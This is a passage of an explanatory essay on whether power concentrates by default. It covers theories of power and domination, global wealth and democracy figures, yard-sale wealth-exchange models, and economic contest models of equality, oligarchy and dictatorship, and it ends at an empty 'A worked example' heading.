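# Does power concentrate by default, and can a decentralised future with real human agency be achieved under current institutions?

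## What it means for power to concentrate by default

Power concentrates when fewer people, firms or governments make the decisions that affect everyone else. Kings concentrated power by absorbing the lands of rival lords, companies do it by buying competitors, and some elected presidents do it by overriding the courts and parliaments meant to check them. Power also disperses when empires break up, monopolies lose their customers, or crowds bring down dictators. Writers from Machiavelli and Montesquieu to the founders of the United States recommended mixed constitutions and the rule of law as protection against arbitrary rule, and modern democracies still rest on versions of their advice.

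Authors disagree about whether power concentrates in a few hands unless something stops it, and whether current institutions can keep it spread widely enough for people to direct their own lives and societies. Some of this disagreement arises because they use the same words, especially "power" and "by default", to mean different things.

### Power and its sources

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). Because it is a probability, power comes in degrees, and an actor can have it without using it. A government that would win nineteen out of twenty clashes with its critics is more powerful than one that would win twelve, even in a year when no clash occurs.

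Other theorists use "power" to mean any ability to get something done. Thomas Hobbes defined it as a person's present means of obtaining some future good, and Hannah Arendt as people's ability to act together. Political theorists call this "power to" and call Weber's sort "power over". A village that digs a well gains power to water its fields, and whoever holds the only key to the pump gains power over the village. Theorists disagree about whether "power over" is a kind of "power to" or a separate thing. The distinction matters for studying concentration because "power to" can grow for everybody at once, whereas "power over" cannot, since when one side prevails against resistance, the other gives way.

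Here, a concentration of power means a fall in the number of independent actors whose agreement or resistance affects important decisions. Nine judges whom a president can dismiss at will do not count as nine independent actors, because in practice they are an extension of the president.

Counting actors has a limit, however, because spreading power among many actors does not by itself free the people under them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young saw power as a relation between people, while others had treated it as a thing that some hoard and others lack. She argued that in industrial societies such as the United States, power is "widely dispersed and diffused" but domination is still tight. A tenant, for example, may answer to a landlord, an employer and a welfare office, none of them very powerful, and still have very little freedom to act.

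The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, sorted power by what it rests on:

- Ideological power rests on what people believe and hold sacred. When Pope Gregory VII excommunicated the German king Henry IV in 1076, many of the king's own princes turned against him.
- Economic power rests on control over what people need to make a living. The only employer in a mining town can set wages there.
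- Military power rests on organised force, as when a general's troops surround the capital and he dictates terms to the cabinet.
- Political power, in Mann's narrower use of the phrase, rests on the central administration of a territory. A state that registers land, levies taxes and issues passports can reach every household without firing a shot.

People who hold one kind of power often use it to get another, and the general in the example may well make himself president. But different people can also hold the four kinds for a long time. Gregory had few soldiers, and rich merchants in many monarchies had no say in the law. Power can therefore concentrate within one kind, as when a firm takes over its whole market, or across several, as when a ruler acquires the army, the treasury and the church. A country could have strong competition between firms but little separation between wealth and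 government.

### Three claims behind "by default"

Something happens by default if it happens when nobody tries to prevent it. People who say that power concentrates by default may still mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The boldest version of the claim is that concentration is inevitable, meaning that power ends up in few hands whatever anyone does. A single society that kept power widely spread for a long time, despite serious attempts to seize it, would refute this. But the claim needs a time limit, such as a generation or three centuries, because otherwise a defender can always reply that power will concentrate there later.

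A more modest claim is that power usually concentrates where countermeasures are absent. A long-lived republic doesn't refute this, because its courts, elections and term limits are countermeasures. Testing the claim means comparing otherwise similar societies with and without such safeguards. The claim would be false if power usually stayed dispersed in the societies without them. If power usually concentrated in both groups, the claim would hold, but the safeguards would look useless.

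That comparison is hard to make. Few societies lack safeguards entirely, and the ones that adopt strong safeguards may be those where power was already dispersed, so the earlier dispersion could be mistaken for an effect of the safeguards. It is also unclear what counts as a countermeasure. A baron who fights an overly powerful king to save his own estate is in a sense acting deliberately, but he has no plan to keep power dispersed in general. It seems best to treat self-interested resistance like his as part of the default, and to reserve "countermeasure" for rules and bodies that people set up to limit power. If resistance like the baron's also counted as a countermeasure, almost nothing would happen by default.

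The remaining claim is that concentration is one of several stable outcomes, and that a society's starting point decides which one it reaches. Let *s* be the strongest actor's share of total power, and suppose, for illustration, that there is a threshold at 40%. Below it, the rivals together outweigh the leader and have reason to combine, so *s* falls back. Above it, the leader can buy or crush them one at a time, and *s* climbs towards 100%. A society that starts at 30% will recover from a shock that raises *s* by five points, but not from one that raises it by fifteen. Under both the inevitability claim and the claim about the usual result, *s* climbs from every starting point, but only the second claim allows institutions to push it down. Evidence that societies with very different starting points converged on much the same distribution of power would refute the claim that there are several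 stable outcomes.

These claims have different practical implications. If concentration is inevitable, designing constitutions to prevent it is a waste of effort. If it is the usual result without safeguards, the safeguards need constant upkeep. If there are several stable outcomes, dispersed power can largely persist without upkeep in normal times, and the danger is a single shock so large that society cannot return to dispersed power afterwards.

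Power can also concentrate without becoming permanent. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call concentration "extreme" only when a small group severely disempowers the majority and the resulting order reinforces itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. Many past regimes severely disempowered the majority and then fell. Claims of lock-in, a state in which nobody can remove or correct whoever holds power, therefore need their own evidence.

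Authors do not always say which claim they are making. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a career advice organisation, calls concentration through AI "not a foregone conclusion" and lists forces that push in each direction. It therefore rejects the claim that concentration is inevitable, but does not choose between the other two claims.

### Human agency and the kindly master

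The best-known explanation of why it matters how many people decide, even when the decisions are good, comes from Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher who has rebuilt an ancient Roman idea of freedom. For the Romans, a free person (*liber*) was someone without a master (*dominus*), or a "boss", as Pettit puts it in an interview in the magazine Persuasion.

The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is a group of slaves whose well-meaning master may legally whip them on a whim but mostly leaves them alone. Pettit and other republicans (a school of philosophy, not a political party) think these slaves are unfree because everything they enjoy depends on his goodwill. A slave who learns to read his moods and stay on his good side has a better life but is as unfree as before. On the view of liberty that Isaiah Berlin called negative, a person is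 free to the extent that nobody interferes, so these slaves have a good deal of freedom, more than a brutal neighbour's slaves, and the one who stays on his master's good side becomes freer year by year. Republicans also apply their argument to a colony that a distant empire governs lightly. Joseph Priestley wrote of the American colonists in 1769 that a power able to take one penny from them could take "the last penny they have".

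Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts his account of domination with single choices. Someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Someone dominates the choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never use it. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses to let him talk at election time. The worker still speaks only with the employer's permission. Traditional writers called such power "arbitrary", meaning unchecked, so even a master who always decides wisely has arbitrary power.

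Pettit's standard is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, at least in the choices that matter for a decent life, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. He does not ask for complete protection against everybody else, which nobody can have. Law has to define the liberty to make these choices, though social norms can help defend it.

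What counts as checking power is less settled. On one account, effective and commonly known rules are enough, while another holds that the people affected must control the power themselves, directly or indirectly. Pettit illustrates such control with a woman, Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and orders him to return it only on a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob is not her master, because he refuses her on her own instructions. Human agency, meaning people's real ability to shape the decisions that govern their lives, requires something like Andrea's position, since fair rules that people had no hand in making would protect them but leave them with little agency.

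Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, has challenged Pettit from a similar position. In Kolodny's view the deeper wrong is subordination, or standing beneath another person in a hierarchy. It can arise from having less power over third parties or from lower status, as well as from being in someone's power. Pettit points out that subordination on this account depends on how the parties regard and treat their unequal power, whereas one person can dominate another who is unaware of it. Kolodny also holds that only individual people can subordinate one another, because ranking a person below a collective body would be a kind of category mistake. This is a drawback for a study of concentration, since a ministry or a company may hold the power, and Pettit's account readily covers such collective agents.

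Opponents of both hold that what matters is how people's lives go and whether decisions are good, regardless of who makes them. Utilitarians, who judge arrangements by the well-being they produce, are the obvious defenders of this view. They can start from a point that republicans grant, which is that a kind master's slaves are better off than a cruel master's. If suffering is what makes slavery evil, removing the suffering removes most of the evil. Patients do not want to decide how a surgeon operates. Parents have largely unchecked power over small children, and few people would want to end it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always by known and non-arbitrary rules. Few people would want to live there, even though no member has a master.

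These examples show that non-domination cannot be the only thing worth having, which many republicans accept. A deeper objection, which goes back to William Paley in 1785, is that "non-domination" is only an obscure name for security against interference, so people have nothing to complain about if the chance of interference is tiny. Pettit replies that the chance may be tiny only because people have an exceptionally benevolent master, in which case they still have a master. The republican remedy is to reduce the master's power or his subjects' dependence on him, since improving his character changes neither.

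The disagreement is over a hypothetical master whose kindness is permanently guaranteed. People who still see a wrong in his position value agency for its own sake. The others object only to the misuse of concentrated power, though they may still oppose concentration because real masters change their minds, go bankrupt, or die and leave the estate to a worse son. On this welfare view, the case against concentration depends on how unchecked rulers behave and whether good ones last. Pettit's case does not depend on this, which makes it harder to overturn but easier to dismiss for someone who does not share his intuition about the slave.

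### Current institutions and the present distribution of power

"Current institutions" means existing arrangements at three levels. Within countries, they are elected governments with divided powers. In the economy, they are company law, which sets out what directors owe to shareholders, and competition law, which lets authorities block mergers and punish the abuse of a dominant position. Between countries, they are sovereign states with no world government above them, so no court or police force can compel a strong state to obey. The term includes new laws that existing parliaments could pass in the ordinary way, but not a world parliament.

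How concentrated is power under these arrangements? No single number measures it, and the usual figures describe resources or rights.

The United States has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections from October 2025, puts its output at over $31.8 trillion, or about 26% of the world total of $123.6 trillion. The five largest economies together produce more than 55%. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, raised the projected world total to $126.3 trillion, which would make the American share about 25% if the American figure stayed the same. Statistics Times (2026), using the October data, puts China $11.2 trillion behind the United States, which makes its share roughly 17%. After adjusting for local prices, China's economy is the largest.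 Millions of households and firms earn each country's output, so neither share belongs to one decision-maker.

Single companies are much smaller. According to 80,000 Hours, none earns as much as 1% of world output, which was about $1.2 trillion in 2025 based on the IMF's total. Comparing a firm's sales with a country's output overstates the firm's relative size, because sales include what it pays suppliers while output counts only the value added. However, a company with a small share of the world economy can still have great power in one market or town.

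The broadest count of political rights comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which collects country ratings from thousands of scholars and other experts. A country is an electoral democracy if its elections are free, fair and recurring, everyone can vote, parties can compete, speech and the media are reasonably free, and the winners actually govern. A liberal democracy also has a parliament and courts that effectively check the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) placed 19% of the world's people in electoral democracies at the end of 2025 and another 7% in liberal ones. Together they make up 26% of people, or about 2.2 billion. The other 74% lived in autocracies, most of them in countries that the institute classes as electoral autocracies.

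These shares are sensitive to where the experts draw the lines. Nord and colleagues moved the United States from the liberal to the electoral category in 2025, which shifted 343 million people, about 4% of humanity. They count 87 democracies but allow that the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Even at the top of that range, the large majority of people do not have elected government with working checks, the part of "current institutions" on which hopes for dispersed power mostly rest.

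## How small advantages grow into concentrated wealth

Wealth is easier to measure than most other sources of power, and physicists and mathematicians have built simple models of how it moves between people. In the best known, the yard-sale model, one person ends up owning everything even though nobody is cleverer or works harder than anyone else. The physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002, and the science writer Brian Hayes named it.

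### A fair game with one winner

At each step of the model, two people meet at random and a fair coin decides who wins. The loser pays the winner a fixed fraction of what the poorer of the two owns. The payment represents the mistakes people make in trade, such as paying $200 for a watch worth $150. It depends on the poorer person's wealth because few people would enter a trade where they could lose far more than they could win.

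The Pudding's *Why the super rich are inevitable*, an interactive essay, sets the stake at 20% of the poorer player's wealth. If the poorer player starts with $1,000 and loses the first toss, she has $800 left. The next stake is then $160, so a win brings her back only to $960. If she wins first, she rises to $1,200 and then loses $240, which also leaves her with $960. As long as she remains the poorer player, one win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 in either order. After fifty wins and fifty losses, she has 13% of her money left.

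The coin is still fair. Two tosses have four equally likely results: $1,440, $960, $960 and $640. Their average is $1,000, but three of the four leave her with less than she started with. Over many tosses, a few lucky players keep the average at $1,000 while the typical poor player loses money. Moukarzel (2011), in *Multiplicative Asset Exchange with Arbitrary Return Distributions*, explains this as a difference between two kinds of average. The ordinary average of her results stays level, but repeated multiplication makes her typical wealth follow the geometric average, which falls. An opponent with $10,000 risks only 2% of her wealth on the same $200 stake, so she can survive a long run of bad luck.

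The size of the stake determines how fast this happens. One win and one loss at stake *f* together multiply the poorer player's wealth by 1 − *f*². At a 20% stake, her typical wealth halves in about 34 tosses, but at 1% this takes nearly 14,000. The final outcome is certain in both cases, though at 1% it may take longer than anyone's lifetime.

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap in wealth between two people picked at random (allowing the same person to be picked twice), divided by twice the average wealth. If everyone owns the same amount, it is 0. If one person in a population of 100 owns everything, it is 0.99, and with a single owner it approaches 1 as the population grows. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2018), Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues build on their earlier proof that in a very large yard-sale economy the Gini coefficient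 never falls and eventually reaches 1.

*Local wealth condensation for yard-sale models with wealth-dependent biases* (Börgers and Greengard, 2024) gives a more elementary proof for a finite population, based on the squares of people's shares of total wealth. Suppose two people with shares *x* and *y* toss a coin for a stake *s*. The winner gains *s* and the loser loses *s*, so on average the trade raises the sum of their squared shares from *x*² + *y*² to *x*² + *y*² + 2*s*². But the sum for the whole population cannot exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero. If everyone can trade with everyone, that happens only as one person comes to hold all the wealth.

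Each person's chance of being the final owner equals their starting share, and being more cautious does not change it. If some pairs cannot trade with each other, several people can end up rich, each with only poor trading partners.

### Taxes, advantages and the threshold

Boghosian and colleagues then add a tax that takes the same fraction of everybody's wealth and shares the proceeds equally, which moves wealth from people above the average to people below it. In The Pudding's simulation, redistributing just 0.5% of wealth each round stops a single owner from emerging. But reducing inequality further takes more redistribution. By the formula that Boghosian and colleagues fitted to their results, cutting the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.25 takes about 6.4 times as much redistribution per transaction, and cutting it to 0.10 takes another 6.4-fold increase.

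Rich people may also have better information, better lawyers or cheaper credit. Boghosian and colleagues represent such advantages by biasing the coin towards the richer party in proportion to the gap between the two fortunes. The outcome depends on the strength of this bias, *ζ* (zeta), and the rate of redistribution, *τ* (tau). While *ζ* is below *τ*, no single agent in a very large population holds a noticeable share of the total. Once *ζ* exceeds *τ*, a fraction 1 − *τ*/*ζ* of all wealth "condenses" on one agent. That agent holds a fifth of all wealth when *ζ* is 25% larger than *τ*, and half when *ζ* is twice *τ*.

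Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang, in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, work out how the oligarch's share *c* changes over time:

d*c*/d*t* = *c* [*ζ*(1 − *c*) − *τ*]

A small share grows at a rate close to *ζ* − *τ*. Growth slows as less is left to win, and stops when the share reaches 1 − *τ*/*ζ*. A share that starts above this level falls to it. Here *τ* is the rate on the very richest, so a tax that falls heavily on the middle class but lightly on billionaires does not move the threshold.

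*Wealth condensation in a multiplicative random asset exchange model* (Moukarzel, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier version with an abrupt transition. In that version, the odds depend only on which party is poorer, not on the size of the gap. If each trade stakes a fraction *f* of the poorer party's wealth, her critical chance of winning is ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln((1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*)), or about 55% for a 20% stake. At 54%, one agent eventually takes everything even though the poorer party gains 1.6% of her wealth per trade on average, while at 56% wealth settles into a lasting spread. When the bias instead grows smoothly with the gap, an oligarch's share is small just past the threshold and grows slowly. How much warning a society would get therefore depends on which version is more realistic.

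Both versions are evidence that wealth concentrates where nothing counteracts it, and that concentration is not inevitable. They don't support the idea that the starting point decides the outcome, at least while *τ* and *ζ* stay fixed.

### How well the model fits real economies

*The Affine Wealth Model* (2016), which extends the yard-sale model to people in debt, produces a Gini coefficient very close to that of the data it was fitted to. But it has three adjustable parameters, and models with quite different mechanisms also produce realistic distributions. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (Greenberg and Gao, 2023) describes one by Ian Wright in which people start out equal, then hire one another, pay wages and sell goods. They end up divided into employers, employees and the unemployed, with a few large fortunes. A good fit therefore cannot show that luck in trading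 produced any actual country's wealth distribution.

The basic yard-sale model moves a fixed stock of wealth around, so one person's gain is always another's loss. It has no production, wages or saving. *Why Money Trickles Up* (2011) quotes a 2006 objection by the economists Gallegati, Keen, Lux and Ormerod that models of exchange alone cannot describe how industrial economies generate income. The physicist Joseph McCauley disputed parts of their critique in *Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, but wrote that he had long made much of the same criticism. Boghosian and colleagues also accept that the model needs production and consumption before anyone uses it to judge policy.

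In *Simulation of a generalized asset exchange model with economic growth* (Liu, Lubbers and colleagues, 2021), growth prevents wealth from condensing only if it raises small fortunes by a larger percentage than big ones. Total wealth grows each round, and each agent's share of the increase is proportional to their wealth raised to a power *λ* (lambda). If *λ* is 0, everyone gets the same amount. For any *λ* below 1, everyone's wealth eventually grows and people keep changing places in the ranking. At 1 or above, wealth condenses and the ranking freezes. The reason is easiest to see at exactly 1, where growth raises every fortune by the same percentage, so the coin flips alone still determine relative positions.

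According to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of its 2026 report, the wealth of billionaires and centi-millionaires has grown by about 8% a year since the 1990s, nearly twice as fast as that of the poorer half of humanity. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of already being rich, because people enter the group when their fortunes grow fast. The richest tenth now own three-quarters of the world's wealth, and the poorer half own 2%. The top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own over 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reported that they own almost €1 billion each on average, compared with about €6,500 for a person in the poorer half.

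Wealth is very unequal in these figures, but far less concentrated than at the end of the yard-sale game. An average member of the top group has about a millionth of the world's wealth. Boghosian and colleagues suggest that a national Gini coefficient above 0.6, which most countries have, probably means that wealth has condensed. If so, one person or a tiny handful should hold a sizeable part of each of those countries' wealth, yet nobody in the United States owns even 2% of American wealth. The sixty thousand people in the top group are also independent actors with rival businesses and different politics, so how much power their wealth concentrates depends on whether they act together.

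### Returns on capital and dominant firms

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), the French economist Thomas Piketty explains the concentration of wealth without relying on chance. He argues that the return on capital, *r*, normally exceeds the economy's growth rate, *g*, so inherited fortunes grow faster than wages and output. If a family earns 5% a year on its capital and spends a fifth of that income, its fortune grows by 4% a year. If the economy grows by 1.5% a year, the fortune more than triples relative to the economy in fifty years.

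Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard economist, replied in *Yes, r > g. So What?* (2015) that heirs also spend their capital, divide it among children and pay taxes on it. He estimated that *r* would therefore have to exceed *g* by more than about seven percentage points a year for family fortunes to outgrow the economy indefinitely. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (2015), compared many countries over time and found no evidence that a larger gap between *r* and *g* raised the top 1%'s share of income. They concluded that institutions and technology matter more than any general law.

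Mankiw's calculation works better for a family with €5 million than for one with €5 billion. He assumes that heirs spend about 3% of their wealth every year, which would be €150 million for the richer family. The gap between *r* and *g* amplifies whatever advantage rich families already have, though it does not produce concentration by itself. The forces that Mankiw expects to shrink fortunes seem weakest for the largest ones.

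Markets can also concentrate. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor and colleagues used American census data to show that the four largest firms' share of sales in the average manufacturing industry rose from 38% to 43% between 1982 and 2012. Other sectors also became more concentrated, and wages fell furthest as a share of sales in the industries that concentrated most. Autor and colleagues attribute this mainly to tougher competition, because a slightly better firm wins a much larger market when customers can easily compare sellers. The economist Thomas Philippon, in *The Great Reversal* (2019), blames weak competition enforcement and lobbying for much of the trend.

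In *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (2021), Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that concentration had risen nationally since 1990 but fallen in local markets. When a national chain opens a shop in a town, its national share rises and the town's shoppers have another place to shop. This result weakens the case that customers have become more dependent on a single seller, but the worry about political power remains because fewer companies still make decisions for more of the economy.

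### What disperses wealth

Inheritance disperses wealth where law or custom divides estates. If each generation has three children and splits everything equally, a great-grandchild gets one twenty-seventh of the original fortune. With thirty years between generations, the fortune must grow by about 3.7% a year to keep each heir as rich as the founder. Many European aristocrats left their land to the eldest son alone to prevent this division.

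New businesses can take customers and profits from old ones without spreading wealth much. A start-up that ruins an established firm may replace one billionaire with another. This keeps positions at the top insecure, which is some check on the people who hold them, but the number of rich people barely changes.

Taxes and transfers reduce inequality more directly. The World Inequality Lab finds that they cut income gaps by more than 30% in Europe and in North America and Oceania. But effective income tax rates rise for most of the population and then fall sharply for centi-millionaires and billionaires. In the yard-sale model, the very top is the worst place for a tax to weaken, because the threshold for condensation depends on the rate there. Greenberg and Gao also cite a proof that, in models of this kind, a tax on wealth can prevent condensation but taxes on income alone cannot.

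Walter Scheidel, a historian at Stanford, doubts that peaceful measures alone have ever reduced inequality much. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he surveys inequality from the Stone Age to the present and attributes nearly all large reductions to four kinds of catastrophe. Mass-mobilisation wars destroyed capital and brought inflation and very high taxes. In Japan, the top 1%'s share of income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945, though most wars had no such effect. Communist revolutions expropriated the rich. When states collapsed, their elites lost the offices and rents they lived on. Plagues killed workers but left the land intact, so survivors could demand higher wages. In Scheidel's account, inequality usually rose again once order returned.

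In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström argues instead that wealth spread in Western countries during the twentieth century mainly because ordinary households bought homes and built up pension savings, and that wars and taxes on the rich contributed less. If he is right, education, wages and access to credit can disperse wealth without a catastrophe. The longer historical record supports Scheidel, but for most of it few people could vote or borrow to buy a house, so it is weak evidence about what democracies can do. The catastrophes he describes also complicate the idea that wealth concentrates by default. A plague is not a deliberate attempt to spread wealth, so its effects are part of the default. Without countermeasures, then, the concentration of wealth seems to rise for long periods and occasionally fall suddenly.

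### When wealth buys political power

Political influence can change the outcome of the yard-sale model by letting the rich alter the rules. Suppose *ζ* is 1, and the redistribution rate at the top is 1.2 while the oligarch owns less than 20% of all wealth. The oligarch's share then shrinks towards zero. But if an oligarch with more than 20% can get the rate cut to 0.4, the share climbs to 60% and stays there. The same society now has two stable outcomes, so it matters a great deal whether wealth can change policy in practice.

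*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known attempt to measure how much influence different income groups have on US policy. They collected 1,779 survey questions on proposed changes in federal policy between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They compared the views of people at the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile and organised interest groups. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the other groups' views, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no effect on what the government adopted.

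*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the same questions. Affluent and middle-income people agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. This makes it hard to say that the affluent simply rule the United States, although the count gives a minor regulation the same weight as a major tax cut. It also doesn't answer the republican objection that if middle-income people mostly get what they want because richer people happen to want it too, they depend on that agreement much as a well-treated slave depends on a master's mood. Since the 90th income percentile includes many dentists and middle managers, neither study measures how much influence billionaires have.

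An experiment gives firmer evidence on a narrower point, that campaign donations help people get access to officials. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices. Because the choice was random, knowing about the donations explains the difference. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

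Access of this kind matters most where politicians need private money, and donors are rarely typical citizens. The World Inequality Lab finds that the richest 10% give a disproportionate share of all political donations in France and South Korea. Money has less effect when voters are paying attention and already have opinions about the candidates. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa.

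Wealth also gives little protection against a ruler who controls the police and the courts. In 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, who had been financing opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison, and the state broke up his oil company.

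## How contests for power end in equality, oligarchy or dictatorship

Economists study struggles like the one between Khodorkovsky and the Russian state with contest success functions, formulas that calculate each rival's chance of winning from the rivals' strengths. Unlike the yard-sale model, in which nobody makes any choices, contest models let every player decide how much to spend on becoming stronger. Power concentrates if some players keep spending after others have given up.

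### How much a lead in strength is worth

Jack Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, analysed what happens when people can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He called this condition anarchy and argued that it is a fragile order that nobody designed. His examples in a book chapter with the same title (Hirshleifer, 2009) include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and animals that defend territories.

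Each contestant divides its effort between producing and fighting. If two contestants put *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the first one's odds of winning are (*F*₁/*F*₂)ᵐ. The exponent *m* measures how decisive greater fighting effort is. A contestant that puts in twice as much as its opponent wins 59% of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 89% if it is 3. The exponent matters even more to a contestant that puts in only a hundredth as much, which wins 9% of the time at *m* = 0.5, 1% at *m* = 1 and about once in a million contests at *m* = 3.

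Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if *m* is low enough for the returns to fighting to diminish strongly, and if contestants earn enough to survive. When *m* is low, a gang with more guns than its neighbour gains little from buying even more, so it returns to selling whisky and the neighbour survives. When *m* is high, the stronger gang wins nearly every clash and can take over the weaker one's territory. Anarchy may then give way to a hierarchy, or to a formless condition that Hirshleifer calls "amorphy".

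Power can therefore stay dispersed without a constitution if force is not very decisive and people are not too poor. But a new weapon could make force more decisive, or a run of bad harvests could make people too poor, without anyone intending to concentrate power.

### Why close rivals keep competing

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022), model a long contest between the state and civil society. The state might build power by hiring police and tax collectors, and society by organising unions, newspapers and protest movements. Each side loses power that it doesn't maintain, and building power quickly takes more resources per unit than building it slowly.

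In this model, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths, *x*₁ and *x*₂:

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*λ*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)))

Here *λ* (lambda) plays a similar role to Hirshleifer's *m*. If *λ* is 2.5, a side that leads by one unit wins 92% of the time, whether the strengths are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. In Hirshleifer's formula with *m* = 1, a contestant with 11 units beats one with 10 only 52% of the time, and a contestant with no strength never wins. Which formula is more realistic probably depends on the contest. An extra battalion matters less between large armies than between small ones, whereas a hundred extra votes in parliament matter much the same however many people voted.

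Under the formula, a little more power raises a player's chance of winning, *p*, at a rate of *λp*(1 − *p*) per unit. With *λ* at 2.5, this rate is 0.625 for a player with an even chance, but only 0.225 for one with a 90% or 10% chance. American presidential campaigns concentrate their spending on closely fought states for much the same reason.

Evenly matched rivals therefore have a strong incentive to keep building, but building quickly takes so many resources that neither pulls far ahead. Both become more powerful, but their relative positions hardly change. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run just to stay where she is. Once a large gap opens, both sides have less to gain from extra power, and the weaker one may stop trying. This is called the discouragement effect. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests,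 All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) reviews laboratory evidence for it.

With only two players, a large gap discourages both equally, because one side's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so something else must widen the gap. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Freddie Papazyan, 2025), which extends Acemoglu and Robinson's model, attributes the widening in their model to cost. Players below a certain size pay extra for each unit of power they build, so the stronger side can keep building when the weaker one cannot.

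The initial balance of power between state and society determines how the contest between them ends. If they begin with similar strength, in what Acemoglu and Robinson call the "narrow corridor", both grow strong and neither controls the other. If the state begins far stronger, it becomes despotic, and if society begins far stronger, the state stays weak. A despotic state ends up less powerful than one that faces a strong society, because it has no close rival pushing it to grow stronger.

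### Papazyan's model of many contenders

Papazyan, an economist at Texas Tech University, allows any number of players, *N*. A player can be a family that passes power down the generations, or a group such as a party, a class or an ethnic community. Power can consist of money for lobbying, political connections, organisation or weapons.

In each period, players inherit their predecessors' power, less some depreciation. They decide how much to add, up to a maximum level, and then compete for a prize such as public funds or natural resources. Unlike in the yard-sale model, luck in one round does not carry over to the next, because the winner consumes the prize. Papazyan notes that if winners gained power from their victories, unequal outcomes would become more likely.

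Player *i* wins with probability

*p*ᵢ = e^(*λx*ᵢ) / (e^(*λx*₁) + e^(*λx*₂) + … + e^(*λx*ₙ))

The top of the fraction measures how effective the player's power is, and the bottom is the total for all players, including that one. The gain from a little more power is still *λp*(1 − *p*). A player adds power as long as this gain exceeds the cost of adding it, and otherwise lets its power decline.

Only three kinds of outcome are stable, in the sense that a society returns to them after a small disturbance:

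- Under equality, either everyone holds the maximum amount of power or nobody holds any.
- Under oligarchy, two or more players hold the maximum and the rest hold nothing.
- Under dictatorship, one player holds power, possibly less than the maximum, and everyone else holds nothing.

Equality, oligarchy or dictatorship lasts only if people with maximum power find it worth maintaining and people with no power find it not worth building any. In-between arrangements do not last. With at least three players, if two hold different amounts of power below the maximum, the stronger one gains more from the next unit and pulls ahead. The gap therefore widens in Papazyan's model without the cost advantage that widens it in the two-player model.

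A contest between three players can end in equality, dictatorship or oligarchy, depending on where they start. If they start close together, they drive one another up to the maximum. If one starts far ahead, the other two eventually give up. If two start close together and well ahead of the third, their competition leaves the third behind.

Papazyan's main result is that equality at maximum power breaks down once *N*, the number of players, is large enough. Among *N* equals, each wins with probability 1/*N*, so the gain from extra power is *λ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². This falls towards zero as *N* grows, but the cost of maintaining power stays the same. A player with one equal rival has good reason to keep up, but when there are ninety-nine, a little more power hardly improves its chances. The result doesn't depend on the exact formula, because equal players' chances must shrink as their number grows.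 Papazyan offers it as an explanation of the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that large organisations always come under the control of a few leaders.

A dictator with no powerful rival still has reason to maintain power, because each powerless person has a small chance of winning. These chances add up, so a dictator over more people needs more power to stay ahead of them all.

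### A worked example

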